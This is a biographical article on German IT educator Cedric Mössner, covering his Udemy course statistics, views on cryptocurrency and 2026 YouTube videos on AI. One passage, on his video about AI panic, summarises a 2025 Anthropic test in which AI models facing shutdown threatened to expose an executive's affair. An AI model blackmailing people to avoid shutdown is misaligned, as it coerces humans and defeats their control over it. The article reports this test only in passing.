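# Cedric Mössner and The Morpheus Tutorials

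## Studies in Karlsruhe, the YouTube channel and the paid courses, 2012 to 2023

Cedric Mössner is a German computer scientist who teaches programming, IT security and machine learning online. In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Mössner is known for The Morpheus Tutorials, the German-language YouTube channel he created. He also offers courses on Udemy, an online marketplace where independent instructors publish free and paid video courses.

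### Education and first years of teaching

Mössner studied computer science at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), focusing on cryptography, IT security and machine learning, according to *Cedric Mössner*, an undated one-paragraph biography on the German cryptocurrency website BTC-ECHO. The biography does not give the years of his studies or list a degree.

BTC-ECHO dates Mössner's teaching from 2012. Its biography lists YouTube among the platforms on which he lectures but does not name The Morpheus Tutorials, so the channel may have opened that year or later. The earliest material in his catalogue of paid Udemy courses dates from June 2017, so he taught elsewhere for about five years, most likely on YouTube, the only other platform that BTC-ECHO names.

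The channel's early subjects and growth are harder to establish, and there is no dated subscriber or view count for these years. Two small references on programmers' websites are probably to it. GitLab's *TheMorpheus407* lists a small Java library that another developer wrote and that was last updated on 22 September 2018. The library connects a program to the "challenge api" (an interface for exchanging data between programs) of a German YouTuber called TheMorpheus407. If the YouTuber is Mössner, as the name suggests, he was setting his viewers coding challenges by 2018 and had built some infrastructure for them.

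The other trace is a collection of community resources on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account "themorpheustutorials". srclog's *resources*, an aggregator's entry for the collection, covers August 2021 to June 2023 and lists six stars (bookmarks by other users) and eight forks (copies made by others to work on). Neither website gives Mössner's name, and the counts are too small to indicate the size of a YouTube audience.

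### The Udemy catalogue

BTC-ECHO calls Mössner a lecturer "on e-learning platforms", which does not imply a university position. Udemy, for example, does not require its instructors to hold a teaching post. In *Welches sind die Ziele und Werte unserer Gemeinschaft*, a German-language page for instructors, the company argues that the best teachers are not necessarily in schools or universities, and that anyone with useful knowledge can publish a course and earn money from it.

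The undated entry *Cedric Mössner* on Comidoc, an independent index of Udemy courses, lists 37 active courses and five removed ones, 306 hours of material, 31,024 students, and an average rating of 4.09 from 3,192 reviews. The first content dates from June 2017 and the last from February 2023.

The total of 31,024 "students" appears to be a sum of course enrolments, in which someone who registers for three courses counts three times. Comidoc gives separate enrolment figures for 32 of the 37 active courses, and these add up to roughly 27,200. The remaining 3,800 or so is about what five more courses of similar popularity would add. If so, the number of different people is lower, but there is no way to tell by how much. Registering also doesn't mean that someone finished a course, or even started it.

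The table sorts the 32 courses by subject. Some placements are a matter of judgement. For instance, the table lists TypeScript under languages because it is a programming language, though it is used mostly for websites.

| Subject | Courses | Enrolments (rounded) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 6 | 7,100 | 38 |
| Programming languages and scripting | 10 | 6,100 | 97.5 |
| IT security and networks | 5 | 4,800 | 41 |
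| Data and machine learning | 5 | 4,000 | 31.5 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3,000 | 5 |
| Theory | 4 | 2,200 | 38 |

Web development ranks first only because of one free course, a two-hour introduction to React, a toolkit for building website interfaces. The course has 4,700 enrolments, the most on the list. Without it, web development would have about 2,400 and rank behind languages, security and infrastructure. The only other free course, on a machine-learning tool, has 3,300 enrolments. Together, the two free courses account for 8,000 of the 27,200 enrolments, almost three in ten.

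A free enrolment is also weaker evidence of interest than a paid one, because it takes only a click. The 30 paid courses have around 19,200 enrolments in total, an average of about 640 each, while the two free ones average 4,000. The paid total is the better starting point for estimating how many people chose to pay for Mössner's teaching. It can't be used to calculate income, because buyers did not necessarily pay the list price, which was $19.99 for twenty of the paid courses and between $13.99 and $49.99 for the others.

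Five of the 30 paid courses account for half of all paid enrolments. The largest, on hacking websites and web applications, has 2,800 enrolments. The next largest are a course that promises to teach "all" programming languages (2,300) and one on Docker (2,200), a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same on any computer. The other two cover computer networks (1,200) and algorithms and data structures (1,100). Fifteen of the paid courses have fewer than 360 enrolments each.

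A course's length seems to have had little to do with how many people enrolled. The longest, a 37-hour beginners' course in the programming language Python, has 496 enrolments, while a 90-minute course on DevOps, the practice of developing and operating software as one continuous process, has 826.

The security courses are the closest in the catalogue to his studies. Besides the course on web applications, there are 15.5 hours on networks, network security and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Shorter courses cover safe passwords (320 enrolments), attacks on compiled programs and how to write C code that resists them (280), and Ghidra (201), a tool for taking malicious software apart to see how it works. A further 17 hours on theoretical cryptography appear under theory in the table.

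That cryptography course has 676 enrolments, more than the Python course for beginners, and ranks in the upper half of the paid courses. The eight-hour formal logic course has 340, and the digital signal processing course has 113. These are university subjects, and an instructor who cared only about sales would probably have left some of them out.

### Dates and ratings

Comidoc dates each course by its last update, so a course may have appeared earlier than its listed date but not later. Mössner last updated his courses on TypeScript, formal logic and the programming language Rust in July 2017, and one on building graphical interfaces in Python in August 2017. Since nothing in the catalogue is older than June 2017, all four must have appeared within about three months of his start on Udemy. They total 16.5 hours of video, a fast pace unless he had prepared some of the material beforehand.

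He last updated 15 of the 32 courses in 2020 and seven in 2021, most recently in October 2021. The material from February 2023 must belong to a course that the index does not list separately. The update dates matter to prospective students because an old course on a web toolkit may teach commands that no longer work, although a 2017 course on formal logic is still as good as it was.

The Udemy rating of 4.09 out of five stars rests on about one review for every ten enrolments, and the reviewers are self-selected. Comidoc's *Jannis Seemann* lists 17 active courses, 317,746 students and an average rating of 4.54 from 57,615 reviews for another instructor who teaches programming in German on Udemy. Seemann started in November 2015, a year and a half before Mössner, and has ten times as many students with fewer than half as many courses. One competitor can't represent the market average, and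 Seemann may well be unusually successful. Still, Mössner's catalogue stands out more for its breadth than for its sales, though the comparison leaves out his YouTube audience.

### Views on cryptocurrency

The subjects Mössner studied suggest that his interest in cryptography also led him to cryptocurrencies, digital money that relies on cryptographic methods instead of a central bank. According to BTC-ECHO, he wants to teach as many people as possible about the technology and demonstrate its advantages. BTC-ECHO names no course of his on the subject. The biography mentions his work on Udemy, so it is unlikely to date from before June 2017.

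It gives political reasons for his interest in cryptocurrencies. Mössner regards them as an important tool for a society that lives online, and he wants them to be honest, meaning that they grant no individual any privileges. He also wants them to keep platforms such as WikiLeaks accessible, because he thinks everyone should be able to read the confidential documents it publishes. Finally, he argues that people are losing their anonymity as surveillance grows and that cryptocurrencies can restore some of it.

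The biography does not mention prices or investment returns, but it is a short, favourable introduction written in the third person, and it contains no objections to cryptocurrency. It is good evidence of the case he was willing to make in public at the time, but weaker evidence of how he weighed the technology's drawbacks.

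## From machine-learning courses to videos about AI, 2018 to 2026

Machine learning was one of Mössner's three main subjects in Karlsruhe, and he added it to his paid teaching early. Comidoc lists a course on PyTorch, a programming tool for machine learning, that he last updated in January 2018, within eight months of starting on Udemy. By 2026 he was making long videos about AI for people who may never build a model.

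### Three courses on neural networks

The PyTorch course is advertised as covering six neural networks in 6.5 hours. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. It then applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. A network for reading handwritten digits might take in the brightness of every pixel and end in ten units, one for each digit.

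The weights usually start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, the program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and measures the error. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this process many times turns the random weights into a working model.

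With a framework such as PyTorch, a programmer describes a neural network's layers in a few lines of Python, and the framework works out the weight adjustments automatically. Without one, the programmer would have to write the code for those adjustments and rewrite some of it whenever the design changed. PyTorch can also run the arithmetic on a graphics card, which performs thousands of multiplications at once. The programmer still has to prepare the data, choose the layers and judge the result. TensorFlow, the subject of an 8.5-hour course that Mössner last updated in February 2021, does much the same job.

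His third course is free, runs for 3.5 hours and was last updated in August 2019. It covers Deep Learning Studio, which replaces most of the code with a diagram. The user places a block for each layer, connects the blocks and enters the settings in forms. The training works the same way as it does with code. The diagram suits beginners because it shows the structure clearly and prevents errors such as a missing bracket, but it limits them to the available blocks, whereas code takes longer to learn and allows almost any design.

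The free course has 3,300 enrolments, the PyTorch course 490 and the TensorFlow course 66. The table compares the two paid courses with Mössner's six paid courses on security, including the one on theoretical cryptography.

| | Neural networks | Security and cryptography | All listed paid courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Enrolments (rounded) | 560 | 5,480 | 19,240 |
| Share of enrolments | 3% | 28% | 100% |
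| Hours of video | 15 | 58 | 245.5 |
| Share of hours | 6% | 24% | 100% |
| Enrolments per course (rounded) | 280 | 910 | 640 |

Neural networks were therefore a small part of his paid teaching, and their share of purchases was smaller than their share of the material he recorded. The PyTorch course ranks 14th of the 30 paid courses, almost level with his 37-hour Python course for beginners, but the TensorFlow course ranks 29th, even though its list price was lower ($19.99 against $34.99).

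The courses directly above and below TensorFlow are also about data. One covers data analysis in Python (67 enrolments) and the other covers Spark, a system for processing large data sets (46). Mössner last updated all three between November 2020 and August 2021. They may have come out late and had less time to attract students, or the German-speaking buyers he reached may not have wanted them. Comidoc gives no release dates that would show which explanation is right.

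The split is more even when free courses are included, with neural networks accounting for 14% of all listed enrolments and security for 20%. Many people were curious enough to register for a free introduction. However, these figures don't measure what the YouTube channel covered in those years or what its viewers watched. A video can reach a large audience even if few people would buy a course on the same subject.

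### The shorter name

By 2026 Mössner was publishing as "The Morpheus". Christian Spaan, who runs the German open-source blog s3nnet, recommends "Cedric Mössner alias The Morpheus" as the blog's expert of choice on AI and cybersecurity in its *Rundschau*, a guide to technology channels from 1 September 2026. By June 2026 the German news aggregator tsecurity.de had indexed a YouTube video by The Morpheus, *Youtube zwingt mich dazu* ("YouTube is forcing me to"), though the entry does not mention Mössner.

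On his profile on the social network Mastodon, The Morpheus gave his first name as Cedric in August 2026 and wrote that he had been explaining complicated IT in simple terms since 2012. BTC-ECHO also dates the start of Mössner's teaching to 2012. Together with the German language and the subject matter, this makes it very likely that the YouTube video is his.

The date when Mössner dropped "Tutorials" from the channel's name is unknown. The GitHub account "themorpheustutorials" was still in use in June 2023, but people often keep an old account name after renaming a channel, so the change could have come earlier. In 2018, another programmer referred to a YouTuber as TheMorpheus407. If that was Mössner, the short form was already in use by then, and he may have used both names for years before the change.

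The new name suits his work better. On Mastodon he promises current news on technology, cybersecurity and AI, and does not mention programming courses. Two of his three subjects from Karlsruhe remain, now as news topics. The profile had 3,480 followers and 1,220 posts, but these figures do not indicate the size of his YouTube audience.

### Videos about AI in 2026

The earliest dated video about AI under his name is from August 2026, five and a half years after the last update to the TensorFlow course. The public record does not show when he turned to commentary. It may have been at any point in between, or earlier, since he could have been discussing AI on YouTube while still selling courses on it.

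The August video is about Qwen 3.8 27B, a large language model that runs on a home graphics card. Large language models, the basis of chatbots like ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The "27B" stands for 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 54 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical home card has. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, which a good card can hold. The user then needs no subscription, and the text never has to leave the computer.

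Spaan posted the video on 27 August under the title *So gut wie Opus 5 (low) für meine eigene Grafikkarte?* ("As good as Opus 5 (low) for my own graphics card?"). On 2 September he posted what appears to be the same video, with an identical description, as *Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* ("Opus 4.6 for the home graphics card!"). Opus is a line of models from the AI company Anthropic. The second title compares Qwen with an older Opus model but drops the question mark. Spaan is more cautious in the description than in either title, asking whether Qwen really changes how people can use AI, "or not quite yet".

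The PyTorch course taught students to build six networks, while the Qwen video assesses a model that someone else trained and helps viewers decide whether it is worth using. Both are practical and meant for people who care about what their own hardware can do.

A video on the dangers of AI followed by 1 November, when Spaan posted *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?* ("What is there to the AI panic?"). Its starting point is personal: the speaker's aunt has told him that the subject simply frightens her, and he asks how dangerous the models really are. The chapters move from an experiment to the wider world:

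- "My graphics card blackmails Kyle" (almost ten minutes)
- "Who tests the big models" (eight minutes)
- "What has really happened out there already" (seven and a half minutes)
- "The end of the world in percent" (just under seven minutes)
- "Where we stand right now"

The name Kyle probably comes from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. In it, AI models read a fictional company's emails, learned that an executive called Kyle planned to shut them down, and in many runs threatened to expose his affair. The chapter title suggests that the speaker tried something similar with a model on his own computer. The percentages are most likely researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Such estimates often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can, although definitions vary.

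This video is probably Mössner's, although Spaan credits it to "Linux Guides". The links lead to tube.the-morpheus.de, Mössner's own video site. The site runs on PeerTube, which lets one site show videos from another, so the links don't prove that the video is his. But Spaan would have had little reason to link to a Linux Guides video through Mössner's site, and an experiment on a home graphics card fits with the Qwen video from two months before.

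There is stronger evidence that the third video is Mössner's, s3nnet's *OpenAI stellt die Informatik-Forschung auf den Kopf?!* ("OpenAI turns computer science research upside down?!"), posted on 9 November 2026. Spaan credits it to The Morpheus, and its speaker mentions having studied computer science. The video is about OpenAI's statement that its AI has refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a basic assumption of the field.

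The hypothesis concerns puzzles made of yes-or-no choices. Each rule in the puzzle specifies answers to up to three of the choices, and a solution must match at least one of those answers in every rule. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for n choices, so each additional choice doubles the work. With better methods, each additional choice multiplies the work by less than two, but according to the hypothesis, no method can get that factor below some fixed number greater than one. Computer scientists had used this to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either, and those arguments fail if the hypothesis is false.

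Mössner spends the first fifteen and a half minutes explaining the hypothesis, the next eight and a half on its refutation, and a little over five on the consequences. He ends by asking who does the work when a machine can overturn such an assumption. The news prompted the video, but more than half of the first 29 minutes is an ordinary computer science lesson on the kind of theory he used to teach in his courses on logic and algorithms.

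Three videos in eleven weeks suggest that AI was a regular subject for Mössner by the autumn of 2026. They don't show what share of his videos were about AI, because Spaan blogs about videos that interest him and had already singled out Mössner as an expert on AI. He would tend to pass over Mössner's videos on other subjects.

### Social networks and a video site of his own

The Morpheus also commented on subjects other than AI. In *Youtube zwingt mich dazu*, a video outside that selection, he asks why social networks feel so broken today and whether there is a real alternative to Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. The aggregator recorded 546 views and 68 ratings, or one rating for every eight views. That ratio is more typical of loyal viewers in the first hours after an upload than of a video's whole audience, so the view count does not indicate the channel's reach.

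Mössner was using an alternative himself by 1 September 2026, when Spaan linked to his PeerTube channel. PeerTube, from the French non-profit Framasoft, lets people set up their own video platforms with their own rules. Spaan values its independence from Google, which owns YouTube, because YouTube creators can lose their accounts overnight and face unfounded copyright complaints about their videos. The title of Mössner's video suggests a similar frustration. An independent site would also fit his earlier wish for online tools that give nobody special privileges, though no statement from him connects the two.

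Leaving YouTube altogether would mean giving up a much larger audience. According to Framasoft, PeerTube has 150,000 users in total, fewer than the 191,000 subscribers that Spaan gives for the YouTube channel of the German technology publisher Heise alone. Mössner had not left by late August 2026, when Spaan's first post of the Qwen video still used the YouTube version.
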